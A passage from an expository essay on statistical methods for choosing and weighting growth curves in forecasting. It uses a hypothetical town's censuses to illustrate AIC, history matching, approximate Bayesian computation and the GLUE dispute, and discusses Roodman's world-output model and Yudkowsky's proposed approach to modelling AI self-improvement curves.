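L is the highest likelihood that any curve in the family gives to the record, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better. If the census errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, −2 log L is the total squared mismatch divided by the square of that standard deviation, plus a constant that is the same for every family. The table leaves out the constant, assumes a standard deviation of 1,000 people, and keeps the logistic's ceiling fixed at 30,000. Squared mismatches are in units of (1,000 people)².

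| Family | Parameters | Mismatch | AIC | Forecast for year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 32,700 |
| Straight line | 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 27,400 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 52,000 |
| Logistic | 2 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 25,600 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.06 | 6.1 | 31,400 |
| Five-parameter polynomial | 5 | 0 | 10.0 | 47,000 |

AIC's main use here is to rank the polynomial last despite its perfect fit. It does much less to separate the top four families. Each has two parameters, so the penalty is the same for all four and AIC ranks them in the same order as least squares. The exponential's 1.3-point lead over the hyperbola corresponds to the same factor of two in likelihood as before. AIC therefore gives no new reason to choose between 26,000 and 52,000.

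*Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) explains that AIC judges each fitted model on new outputs at the old inputs, so the score also doesn't measure forecasting ability. For the town, AIC estimates how well each curve would predict the counts of a second team of census takers who counted the same people in the same five years but made different mistakes, not how well it would predict the population in year 60. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2018), in *Assessing Prediction Error at Interpolation and Extrapolation Points*, likewise conclude that such scores cannot estimate the error of extrapolation. They propose replacements that take the new inputs into account and test them on one class of statistical models. Even these replacements need a model that still holds at the new inputs, which is uncertain when we don't know whether growth will level off.

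AIC also cannot replace the choice of candidates. Suppose the forecaster fixes the five-parameter polynomial at its fitted values and calls it a family with one member. It now has no adjustable parameters and no mismatch, so its AIC is zero, the best in the table. Philosophers call this the sub-family problem. The forecaster can reject such a curve only by asking whether anyone had a reason to propose it before seeing the censuses.

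### Yudkowsky's instructions

Yudkowsky asks people to state such reasons openly. His method has three instructions for anyone with a view on how far AI could improve itself:

- Turn the view into growth curves that relate cumulative investment to output, precisely enough that their consequences are a matter of calculation.
- State which historical observations bear on which combinations of curves, and express those observations in numbers that can be compared with the curves.
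- State any further assumptions about how regular the curves are, how probable they are beforehand, and how they constrain one another.

One view in his paper is that AI progress will fizzle out because each further gain requires exponentially more work. This corresponds to a curve on which w units of work produce an improvement of log(w). With 1,000 units, the improvement is 6.908. If the AI adds this to its work and tries again, the improvement is 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing to that figure. Writing the view as a curve turns it into a calculation, so anyone who disagrees has to dispute the curve or its inputs.

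Under the second instruction, someone who holds this view must specify which investment and which output they mean. Yudkowsky reports that for a fixed chess program, exponentially more computing power gives roughly linear gains in playing strength. But Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and chip performance also grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. If performance had followed the logarithm of spending, it would have grown linearly. Even in chess, computing power cannot be the only input. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power because its software was better.

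Counting how often each shape has occurred in history can't settle such cases. Yudkowsky compares that to drawing curve types at random from a barrel. The records describe different relationships that all hold at once, so a good model has to be compatible with all of them.

Constraints between curves can be weaker than they appear. Yudkowsky expects any improvement in intelligence to be easier for human engineers than it was for natural selection, so the engineers' difficulty curve should lie below the evolutionary one. That constraint alone doesn't exclude a history in which engineers take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, even if the second step was much quicker for evolution. To call that history improbable, he has to add that the two curves probably have similar shapes.

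He divides the work into three stages. In the first, a modeller formalises one person's view at a time to find out whether any set of curves makes the argument work. This may show that the argument depends on an odd break. In the second, the modeller combines the separate models into one shared set of building blocks, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations are said to count against them. The modeller does not yet judge which view is right.

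The third stage requires a space of curves broad enough to contain something close to the truth, prior weights that favour simple and regular curves, and Bayesian updating on history. The modeller then samples forecasts from the curves that remain and changes parts of the model to see how much the answers depend on them. Yudkowsky says the whole project would be at least as large as a doctoral thesis and easy to get wrong. Even if it went well, he would expect a handful of crude yes-or-no answers rather than narrow intervals.

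He says he expects history to rule out most regular curves that lack an intelligence explosion, but he had not done the calculation. Much of the argument also depends on what "regular" means. As the smoothness rule for the town showed, a plausible definition can exclude the fastest-growing curve or the slowest before any curve is compared with the historical record.

### Too few curves and too many

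A set of candidate curves can be too narrow to include anything close to the truth. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that growth turned out to be hyperbolic up to some limit, and asking whether the forecaster would be dismayed that no combination of assumptions could have produced that outcome. A forecaster can apply this test by listing the outcomes that informed people consider possible and checking that at least one candidate curve leads to each. The 1960 forecast fails on Yudkowsky's example because no curve in the family it fitted levels off.

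The opposite error is to consider a space of curves so broad that the evidence rules out no outcome. Yudkowsky's check for this is to apply the method to the past course of Moore's Law, because it has been so steady. If the method gives intervals "going off in all directions" where the record ran smoothly, either the prior is too ignorant or the updating is too weak.

The town's first four censuses can be used to test a set of candidate curves by predicting the fifth. Suppose the candidates are all polynomials with four parameters, and the forecaster keeps those within 1,000 people of each of the four counts. The remaining curves predict a fifth count anywhere from 5,000 to 35,000. The town had grown by 20% to 25% in every previous decade. Continued growth at those rates would give about 21,600 to 22,500 people, and the fifth census found 22,000. The polynomials' range contains the right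 answer but is much wider than the town's steady growth justifies. If the candidates are straight lines instead, the range is 19,000 to 22,300.

The straight lines pass this test, but they would fail the first check if the forecaster considered nothing else, because a straight line can't represent a town whose growth speeds up or levels off.

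## Deciding when the record rules a curve out

The town's tolerance was 1,000 people, because each census may be wrong by up to that much. Most records come without such a limit, so the forecaster has to state how far, and in what pattern, observations may depart from a correct curve. Otherwise, no observation can rule out any curve.

### Why a curve needs an error model

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this point in an exchange with Ben Garfinkel about whether economic history is evidence for explosive growth. Garfinkel had examined the hypothesis that, for most of history, the economy's growth rate tended to be roughly proportional to its size. Roodman asked whether anyone could refute it or give it a p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Calculating that probability requires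 specifying a random process that produces mismatches, and "tended to be roughly proportional" doesn't specify one.

The record also cannot rule out any curve when a forecaster writes y = f(t) + e, where e is the error, and says nothing more about e. Whatever curve f is, e can equal the difference between f and the record, so the formula fits exactly. Roodman's example was that f could be the Manhattan skyline.

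The usual remedy is to assume that the errors average zero, have the same distribution at every date and are independent of one another. The errors of a wrong curve tend to violate these assumptions. If a logistic curve levels off in 1950 while the population keeps climbing, for example, every error after 1950 will be positive. Each error may be small, but if errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of ten positive errors in a row is about one in a thousand. The pattern of the errors can therefore rule out a curve even when their size does not. The town's five censuses are too few to show such a pattern.

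The forecaster also has to say whether the randomness affects the counts or the population itself. A census that misses 500 people affects one count, but an epidemic changes the population, and all later growth starts from the new level. If random events change the town's population by about 5% per decade, their combined effect after four decades is typically about 10%, or 2,200 people. A correct curve could then miss the last count by more than 1,000 even if the census takers made no mistakes. When random events change the population itself, testing the growth from each count to the next makes more sense than testing the distance of every count from one fixed curve.

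### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman built a model in which shocks affect growth itself. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives an informal version:

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + ε

Here y is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The constant s sets the pace of growth, δ is a steady gain or loss such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock at each moment. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in the hypothesis that Garfinkel examined. Without δ and ε, output reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive B, so Roodman told Garfinkel that rejecting B = 1 leaves open the more important question of whether B is greater than 0.

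Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is 11 standard errors from 0 (exponential growth) and 9 from 1 (the simple hyperbola), so within this model the record rules out both.

A less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), describes histories that the fitted model generates. Each starts with output of $1.6 billion a year, or four million people living on $400 each. In one of the first 20 simulations, output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. In simulations that start from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman calls infinite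 output impossible. He also notes that the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, as does the 1960 forecast's margin of 5.50 years.

Because Roodman specified the random process, he could test the model against the historical record. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. He did this for 14 dates in all. If the model is right, the 14 percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each date's percentile should be unrelated to the next.

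One result at the 95th percentile means little, since the chance of at least one that high among 14 is about a half. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the earlier high results. Three in a row above the 90th percentile would happen by chance in about 1% of such records. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The low results weaken the 2047 forecast in particular, because it depends on growth accelerating again.

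### History matching

Roodman's test requires a complete description of the randomness, but a method called history matching needs only the typical size of each kind of error. Statisticians introduced it in the 1990s for computer models of oil reservoirs, and researchers have since used it for galaxies, epidemics and climate. *Exploring the potential of history matching for land surface model calibration* (Raoult, Beylat and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's aim as finding which parameter values to rule out, rather than which are best.

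Let x stand for a set of parameter values, f(x) for the model's output with those values, and z for the matching observation. Even with the best possible x, f(x) and z can differ for three reasons:

- Observation error: the measurement is wrong. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is V_obs.
- Model discrepancy: the model simplifies reality, so it makes errors even with its best parameter values. The variance is V_disc.
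- Approximation error: some models take hours or days to run, so researchers replace them with an "emulator", a fast statistical approximation based on a limited number of runs. Its variance is V_em.

If the three errors are independent, their variances add up. The implausibility of x is the mismatch divided by the standard deviation of all three errors combined:

I(x) = |z − E[f(x)]| / √(V_obs + V_disc + V_em)

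E[f(x)] is the emulator's best estimate of the output. For a growth curve with an explicit formula, it is the curve's value, and V_em is zero.

Researchers usually discard x if I(x) is above 3. This threshold comes from the three-sigma rule, which the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim explained in a 1994 paper. If a continuous distribution has a single peak, the probability of a value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean is at most 4/81, or just under 5%. For the bell curve the probability is only 0.3%, but the 5% limit also covers lopsided distributions, so it suits a method that uses means and variances without assuming a particular distribution.

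Researchers call the remaining parameter values "not ruled out yet". A low implausibility may mean that the output is close to the observation, or only that the errors could be large.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose the town starts with exactly 10,000 people and grows by the same percentage every decade, so that percentage is the only parameter. If census errors rarely exceed 1,000 people, a standard deviation of 300 is reasonable. Real towns don't grow by exactly the same percentage each decade, so the forecaster adds a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 400. The combined standard deviation is √(300² + 400²) = 500 people, and an implausibility of 3 corresponds to a mismatch of 1,500.

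With growth of 25% per decade, the curve reaches about 24,400 in year 40, which is 2,400 more than the 22,000 the census counted. The implausibility is 2,400 / 500 = 4.8, so the forecaster discards this growth rate. The table gives the implausibility of four growth rates at each later census.

| Growth per decade | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.0 | Ruled out |
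| 20% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | Survives |
| 22% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Survives |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 | Ruled out |

Every growth rate from 19.7% to 23.8% passes the test, and these rates give forecasts of 29,000 to 36,000 people for year 60. The town's hyperbolic and logistic curves also pass, with highest implausibilities of 1.6 and 1.4, so their forecasts of 52,000 and 26,000 are not ruled out either.

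### Several observations and repeated waves

The table applies the strictest common rule, which discards a parameter value if its implausibility is above 3 for any single observation. Later observations can't restore a discarded value, so researchers can start with a few informative observations and add others afterwards. But a search for the best fit needs all the observations from the beginning, because each one can move the best fit.

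With many observations, however, the strict rule can discard good parameter values. If a correct value has a 5% chance of failing each of 29 independent tests, it passes them all only 23% of the time. If the errors are bell-shaped, the chance of failing each test is 0.3%, and it passes them all 92% of the time. Some researchers allow for this by discarding a value only if its second- or third-highest implausibility is above 3. Others use a combined measure that accounts for correlated errors, so that five low counts from censuses that all missed the same neighbourhood, for instance, are not treated as five separate pieces of evidence.

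Models that need an emulator also require repeated rounds, called waves. Suppose a parameter value misses an observation by 2,000, and the other errors have a combined standard deviation of 500. If the emulator's own standard deviation is 1,200, the total standard deviation is 1,300 and the implausibility is only 1.5. The value remains because the emulator is too imprecise to exclude it. The researchers then run the full model at new points within the remaining region and build a better emulator from the results. If the new emulator's error is negligible, the same mismatch gives an implausibility of 4, and they discard the value. They stop when the emulator's error is small compared with the other errors, when further waves remove little, or when no values remain.

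Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, applied the method to simulations of particle collisions. They studied two models of how quarks and gluons form larger particles, with 19 and 23 adjustable parameters. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values of 19 parameters would take more than half a million runs. Instead, they used about 1,000 initial runs for each model and 800 in each wave, and compared the results with 432 measurements from the Large Electron-Positron collider.

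After three waves, the surviving settings of the first model filled about 0.05% of the original volume. For the second model, five waves reduced the volume to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the original. Volume is the product of all the parameter ranges, so it shrinks much faster than the individual ranges do. On average, each parameter of the first model kept about 67% of its original range, and each parameter of the second kept about 28%.

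Some of the surviving settings formed two separate clusters that matched the data about equally well, so a search for one best fit could have found one and missed the other. A setting could survive without matching every measurement, since Iskauskas and colleagues expected a good one to match about 400 of the 432. Both models also produced roughly 30% too few of one particle, the J/ψ meson. A range that combined the two models would still miss the measured value, because both are too low.

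### An experiment with planted parameters

With real data, nobody knows the correct parameter values, so it is hard to tell whether a method has wrongly discarded them. Raoult and colleagues avoided this problem with a "twin experiment". They chose values for six parameters of ORCHIDEE, a model of the exchange of carbon, water and energy between land and atmosphere, and ran the model for a forest at Fontainebleau in France. They added random noise to the output, with a standard deviation of a tenth of each series' average. They treated the noisy output as observations and tried to recover the six values.

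The best-fit approach looked for the parameters with the smallest total mismatch and put a bell-shaped distribution around them. One search method followed the slope of the mismatch downhill, and the other, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly combined and altered the best parameter sets found so far. The searches started from whichever of their random starting points was closest to the true values, which gave them an advantage.

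For half of the parameters, the true value was still outside the resulting distribution. The search may have stopped at a local minimum, a setting better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The bell shape also assumes that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters near the best fit. In ORCHIDEE, a small leaf area can offset a high capacity to absorb carbon, so very different combinations of values give similar output.

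The searches matched the observations closely. When the researchers repeated them from 200 random starting points, the typical mismatch fell by more than 80% in the year used for fitting. The genetic algorithm's results differed from one another by less than the noise in the data, which suggests that it had fitted some of the noise.

History matching fitted less closely but did not rule out the true values. The researchers ran ten waves of 60 simulations and measured only the overall mismatch in carbon exchange and evaporation. Less than 10% of the original parameter space remained, although two of the six parameters could still take any value in their original ranges. When the researchers also tested features such as the summer peak and the slopes in spring and autumn, nine tests together left 0.01% of the space, which still included the true values. This narrower result is stronger evidence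 for the method, because a very wide range can contain the true values without being informative.

The experiment doesn't show that every best-fit method fails, because the results of the 200 searches, taken together, also included the true values. The main fault was trusting the range around a single fit. However, each run of the genetic algorithm used about as many simulations as all of the history matching, so the 200 searches needed roughly 200 times as many.

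The researchers also had two advantages that a forecaster comparing growth curves with history lacks. ORCHIDEE itself had produced the data, so there was no model discrepancy, and the researchers knew the size of the noise because they had added it.

### How large the model discrepancy should be

Suppose births and deaths alone would make the town grow by 15% per decade, and people moving in account for the rest of its growth. A forecaster who leaves out migration will estimate a growth rate of about 22%. More censuses will narrow the interval around 22% rather than 15%, because the fitted rate includes the growth from migration. If migration then stops, the population after 20 years will be about 29,100 instead of the 32,700 that this forecaster expects.

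Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan analysed this problem in 2014. According to *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2020), the pair argued that even a very simple model can predict accurately only if researchers account for its discrepancy. They also found that researchers need strong prior evidence about the nature of the discrepancy to recover the correct parameter values. Without it, the estimates tend to be wrong and overconfident. The observations alone often can't show whether a mismatch comes from a poor parameter value or a fault in the model.

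For the town, an allowance of 400 people was too small because it ruled out the true growth rate of 15%, which had an implausibility of 9.0 in year 40. Keeping the true rate would require a discrepancy with a standard deviation of about 1,500, which would keep every growth rate from 15% to almost 28%. A standard deviation of 4,000 would keep even a curve with no growth, although the town's population more than doubled.

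Information about migration would help more than a larger allowance. If records showed that newcomers and their children accounted for about 4,500 of the residents in year 40, the forecaster could subtract them before making the comparison. The growth rate of 15% would then fit, and many higher rates would not.

This choice also affects when the record rules out the 1960 population forecast. Its formula typically differed from the population estimates by 7%, which combined errors in the estimates with the formula's own discrepancy. With 7% as the standard deviation, and gaps measured on a logarithmic scale, the formula's implausibility was 1.6 in 1970 and 1.8 in 2000, and it passed 3 in about 2004. But modern population figures are much more accurate than medieval ones. With a standard deviation of 2% and no discrepancy, the implausibility was already 5.4 in 1970. The population that year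 exceeded the formula's figure, which counts against the formula as much as a shortfall would.

There is no standard formula for choosing the discrepancy. Iskauskas and colleagues set part of theirs at 1% to 3% of each measurement, and acknowledged that it is difficult to derive this part from the model's behaviour. They also included random variation between simulations, which was larger than the measurement error for about 8% of the measurements. Leaving out this variation could have led them to discard good settings.

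### When no setting matches every observation

A model may be able to match each observation separately but have no single set of parameter values that matches them all. McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*, found something close to this in FAMOUS, a fast, low-resolution climate model. They took 100 runs with different values for seven land-surface parameters and compared the simulated forest cover with observations in the Amazon, Central Africa, South East Asia and North America.

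With the standard settings, forest covered about 30% of the simulated Amazon region, compared with about 60% in reality. The Amazon's implausibility was 3.99, while the other three forests had values below 1.3. Settings that gave the right cover in the Amazon produced about 30 percentage points too much forest in the other tropical regions.

Whether any settings survived depended on the tolerance. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for the observations, about 12% of the settings passed all four tests. At the tightest tolerances that McNeall and colleagues tried, none did. McNeall and colleagues also distrusted the 12%, because these settings were near the edge of the tested range, where the emulator was less reliable, and most were compromises that fitted no forest well, with too little forest in the Amazon and too much elsewhere.

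The researchers preferred to conclude that the model had a specific fault in the Amazon. They assumed that it would produce about 30 percentage points too little forest there, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and repeated the test. 57% of the settings then passed, including many that the Amazon data had previously ruled out.

McNeall and colleagues took the 30-point correction from the mismatch at the standard settings, so those settings were almost certain to pass. If every failure were corrected this way, no model could be rejected. But they had other reasons for the correction. The standard settings drew on earlier evidence and experience, and similar parameter values worked for the other three forests, including two tropical ones. They also proposed physical causes that others could check. Real Amazon trees might reach deeper water than simulated ones, or the simulated climate might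 be too hot and dry.

In 2020 McNeall and colleagues tested the second explanation. They built an emulator that took temperature and rainfall as inputs alongside the land-surface parameters, then replaced the simulated climate with the observed one. At the standard settings, the shortfall in Amazon forest fell from 28 percentage points to 8. With a discrepancy of only 1 percentage point, the share of settings that passed the tests for all three tropical forests rose from 1.9% to 28%.

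The land-surface settings had been failing largely because of an error in another part of the model, just as a correct growth curve can fail when paired with a wrong one. Observed temperatures and rainfall gave the researchers a reason to change the model's climate and keep the land-surface settings. However, using the observed climate made the result for Central Africa worse, with simulated forest cover going from 3 percentage points too low to 11 points too low.

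## Weighting the curves that survive

Once a forecaster has discarded the curves that miss the record by more than the tolerance, the remaining curves only give bounds on the forecast. For the town's three curves, these are 26,000 and 52,000 people in year 60. The probability that the population will exceed 40,000 depends on the weight of the hyperbolic curve, because it is the only one that goes that high.

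| Weights of the exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves | Chance of more than 40,000 people | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | 26,000 to 52,000 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 26,000 to 52,000 |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 2% | 26,000 to 33,000 |

The same three curves survive in every row. Some questions need no weights because all three curves give the same answer. For example, all three put the town above 25,000 people. For any other question, the forecaster has to say where the weights come from.

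### Rejection as a Bayesian update

Ruling out curves is the special case of Bayesian updating in which errors up to a tolerance δ are equally probable and larger ones are impossible. The algebra shows which weights this gives the survivors. With θ for a curve, D for the record and L(θ) for the likelihood, Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(θ) × L(θ) / Σ p(θ′) × L(θ′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The probability density of a count is 1/(2δ) if the curve passes within δ of it and zero otherwise. If the five errors are independent, a curve that stays within the tolerance every time has a likelihood of 1/(2δ)⁵. A curve that misses even one count by more than δ has a likelihood of zero. Since 1/(2δ)⁵ is the same for every survivor, it cancels, and the forecaster can use a likelihood of 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside. If P is the total prior probability of the survivors, the rule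 becomes

p(θ | D) = p(θ) / P for survivors, and 0 for all other curves.

The survivors' weights therefore come entirely from the prior. History matching stops earlier and returns the surviving set without probabilities.

The derivation needs a formula for the likelihood, which models with random shocks often lack. Researchers then use approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). They draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a record with them, and keep the values if the simulated record is within δ of the real one. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) proved that the result is exact if the real record equals the model's output at its best parameter values plus an independent error distributed uniformly within δ of zero. Researchers had usually regarded the result as an approximation that improves as δ shrinks.

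The theorem covers other error distributions too. Let π(e) be the probability density of an error e, and c its highest value. The researcher simulates a record X and keeps the parameter values with probability π(D − X)/c. The chance of keeping θ is then

∫ π(D − x) / c × p(x | θ) dx

and the likelihood of θ, allowing for the error, is the same integral without the c. Because c is the same for every θ, the values that the researcher keeps follow the posterior distribution exactly. With a uniform error, the probability of keeping a value is always 1 or 0, which gives the usual procedure.

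In Wilkinson's words, ABC gives "exact inference, but for the wrong model", since real errors are seldom uniform. A 1999 study of 445 Y chromosomes kept simulations that came within 10% of the data on three summary measures. This assumed that each measure was as likely to be wrong by 9% as by 1%, but could never be wrong by 11%. The shape of the assumed error matters as well as its limit. Other researchers found that a graded rule, which accepted close matches more often than distant ones, was more accurate than this cut-off. But they used the same δ for both, which gave the graded rule an error variance only 60% as large.

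### The reward for narrow predictions

Full updating gives more weight to curves that fit the record closely when errors have a bell-shaped distribution. It also gives more weight to a family of curves that predicted the record narrowly than to one that merely allowed it among many other outcomes.

The straight lines that fit the town's first four censuses within the tolerance predicted a fifth count between 19,000 and 22,300, while the four-parameter polynomials predicted one between 5,000 and 35,000. The actual count of 22,000 is consistent with both families. If each family's probability is spread evenly over its range, the count was nine times as probable under the straight lines. If the two families were equally probable after the fourth census, the straight lines would now have a probability of 90% and the polynomials 10%. The straight lines gain probability because their predicted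 range was narrower, and a count of 24,000 would have eliminated them.

Hard rejection gives the same reward if the forecaster puts prior weight on every individual curve. A flexible family spreads its weight over many curves and loses most of that weight when the record rules those curves out. Wilkinson points out that the share of simulations a researcher keeps can be used to estimate how probable the model made the data.

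The reward also depends on how widely the forecaster set the prior. Among exponential curves that start at exactly 10,000 people, those with growth of 19.7% to 23.8% per decade passed the history-matching test. If one forecaster starts with growth rates from 15% to 30% and another with rates from −50% to 100%, both end with the same surviving curves and the same forecasts of 29,000 to 36,000 people. But 27% of the first forecaster's range survives, compared with 2.7% of the second's, so the exponential family gets one tenth as much weight when the second forecaster compares it with other families. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, object to posterior probabilities for whole models partly because a choice with almost no effect on the conclusions within a model can greatly change the comparison between models.

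Yudkowsky applies the reward for narrow prediction to Moore's law, calling it "not completely absurd" to fit one curve tightly to such a regular record. Bayesian updating can produce a similarly narrow forecast by giving more weight to the models that concentrated their probability on the course chips actually took. The forecaster then has to state which assumptions about errors made the forecast narrow, so that others can dispute them.

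He blames intervals "going off in all directions" on weak updating and an overly ignorant prior, two faults that need different remedies. Suppose a forecaster thinks the polynomials' range of 5,000 to 35,000 is too wide and updates harder by cutting the tolerance from 1,000 people to 100. The range shrinks to between 18,500 and 21,500, which excludes the 22,000 people that the fifth census found. The original tolerance was justified because census errors could reach 1,000. The fault was in the prior, which treated wildly bending curves as just as plausible as steady ones.

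### What equal weights mean

Giving every surviving curve the same weight still requires choosing a prior. A family such as the exponentials contains infinitely many curves, so equal weight is undefined until the forecaster picks a quantity over which to spread it.

Suppose a new settlement has 10,000 people and a record so short that it is consistent with every doubling time from 10 to 40 years. If growth is exponential, the population will double between one and four times in the next 40 years, reaching 20,000 to 160,000. The table shows how the forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster weights evenly.

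| Quantity with a uniform prior | Median forecast | 90% credible interval | Chance of more than 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 30,000 | 21,000 to 111,000 | 11% |
| Growth rate | 57,000 | 22,000 to 144,000 | 33% |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | 40,000 | 21,000 to 133,000 | 21% |
| Population after 40 years | 90,000 | 27,000 to 153,000 | 57% |

The first two rows differ because the growth rate r is 0.69 divided by the doubling time T, so equal steps in T are unequal steps in r. A uniform prior on T gives r a density proportional to 1/r². The slowest growth rate is a quarter of the fastest, so it gets 16 times the density. Every row covers the same curves, and each of the four forecasters could claim to have treated them equally.

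A uniform prior on the logarithm gives the same answer whether it is applied to the doubling time or the growth rate, because log(r) is a constant minus log(T). This removes one arbitrary choice, and statisticians often use such a prior for quantities that must be positive. It still conflicts with a uniform prior on the future population. Gelman and Shalizi say the search for a single objectively correct prior has an "uninspiring track record". They prefer to treat the prior as one more assumption in the model that researchers can test against data.

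A better record makes the choice of prior matter less. For the town's exponential curves with growth rates from 19.7% to 23.8%, a uniform prior on the growth rate gives a median forecast of about 32,600 people, and a uniform prior on the doubling time gives about 32,300.

The problem remains when the forecaster compares different forms of curve. With one exponential, one hyperbola and one logistic, equal weights give a one-third chance of a population below 30,000. But logistic curves with ceilings of 40,000 and 50,000 also fit the censuses, and give forecasts of 27,700 and 28,800. If the forecaster lists them separately, the chance of a population below 30,000 rises to three fifths and the hyperbola's weight falls from a third to a fifth, without any new evidence. One remedy is to give each form a total weight and divide it among its versions, but the forecaster must then decide which curves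 count as versions of the same form.

### The GLUE dispute

Hydrologists have argued about how to weight surviving models since the 1990s. Their models predict river flow from rainfall, and very different parameter values often reproduce a flow record about equally well. In 1992 Keith Beven and Andrew Binley proposed Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), a method that keeps many of these values. The modeller runs the model with many random sets of parameter values, scores each set by how well it reproduces the record, and discards those that score below a threshold. The modeller then weights the remaining sets in proportion to their scores and takes the forecast bounds from the weighted spread of their outputs.

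The modeller chooses the score, which doesn't have to be a probability. In their later review, *GLUE* (2014), Beven and Binley emphasise hydrological rather than statistical arguments about the errors in models and data.

Mantovan and Todini argued in 2006 that the method is incoherent. Todini, Martina and Mantovan (2007), in *Predictive probability assessment in hydrological modelling using a formal Bayesian inferential approach*, restated the objection, arguing that the method fails to extract information efficiently from observations. The problem arises when models are weighted by a common score, the share of the variation in river flow that each model explains. Suppose model A scores 0.9 over ten years and model B scores 0.8, giving them weights of 53% and 47%. If they have the same scores over a hundred years, their weights stay the same, even though there is ten times as much evidence.

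A formal likelihood multiplies the evidence from separate periods. If one decade favours curve A by 2 to 1, ten such decades favour it by about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰). For the same reason, a formal update gives the same answer whether the modeller adds the data one decade at a time or all at once. With a score based on averages, the answer may depend on how the modeller adds the data.

Todini and colleagues also object to what GLUE's bounds measure. The spread of the models' outputs measures uncertainty about what a model will forecast, but people near a river need to know how high the water may rise. Growth curves have the same problem. The town's surviving exponentials forecast 29,000 to 36,000 people, but the population could be outside that range even if one of those curves is right, because real towns deviate from smooth curves.

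The critics' method transforms observations and forecasts so that each follows a bell curve, then calculates probabilities from the relationship between them. In their tests on a simple model and a Chinese river basin, it reduced the uncertainty of the forecasts. The calculation still assumes a particular joint distribution, which two series can lack even if each follows a bell curve, although Todini and colleagues say the method avoids assumptions about the distribution of errors.

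Beven, Smith and Freer replied in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* (2008) that formal Bayesian updating is a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about errors. The figure of 1,000 to 1 requires errors in different decades to be independent. If a faulty rain gauge affects all ten decades, they may contain no more information than three independent ones, in which case the odds should be about 8 to 1. Beven and colleagues made fairly small changes to the critics' hypothetical example, giving it errors that the formal likelihood did not describe. Formal updating then produced "well-defined but incorrect" distributions for the parameters.

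This shows that formal updating can be overconfident, but not that GLUE's weights are right. To replace 1,000 to 1 with 8 to 1, the modeller needs to know how the errors are related, and an informal score doesn't show this. Beven and colleagues concede that too little is known about the information in real data to make a reasoned choice between the methods.

Sadegh and Vrugt (2013) narrowed the disagreement in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*. They showed that one version of GLUE, which sets limits around the observations and keeps the models that stay within them, is a special case of ABC. Wilkinson's theorem implies that this version is coherent if the errors are uniform within those limits. The two sides can then argue about whether a uniform distribution describes the errors in rainfall and river flow better than a bell curve does.

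### Updating when every candidate is wrong

So far, one of the candidates could have been true. Suppose instead that a country's population grows by an average of 2.8% a year, with independent, bell-shaped yearly variation that has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A forecaster knows the size of this variation but considers only two average rates, 2% and 4%, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The table shows the result if the recorded growth averages exactly 2.8%, however long the record is. The intervals leave out future yearly variation.

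| Length of record | Posterior probability of 2% | Posterior probability of 4% | 90% interval for growth over the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 39% | 2.7-fold to 7.1-fold |
| 50 years | 90% | 10% | 2.7-fold to 7.1-fold |
| 100 years | 98.8% | 1.2% | 2.7-fold |
| 200 years | 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.7-fold |

At 2.8% a year, the population would grow 4.0-fold. The interval contains this figure after 50 years of data but excludes it after 100. The probability-weighted average of the two rates also gets worse, falling from 2.8% after ten years to 2.0% after a century.

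Gelman and Shalizi explain this behaviour with a general result. For a long record of n observations, the posterior probability of θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) × exp(−n × (d(θ) − d*))

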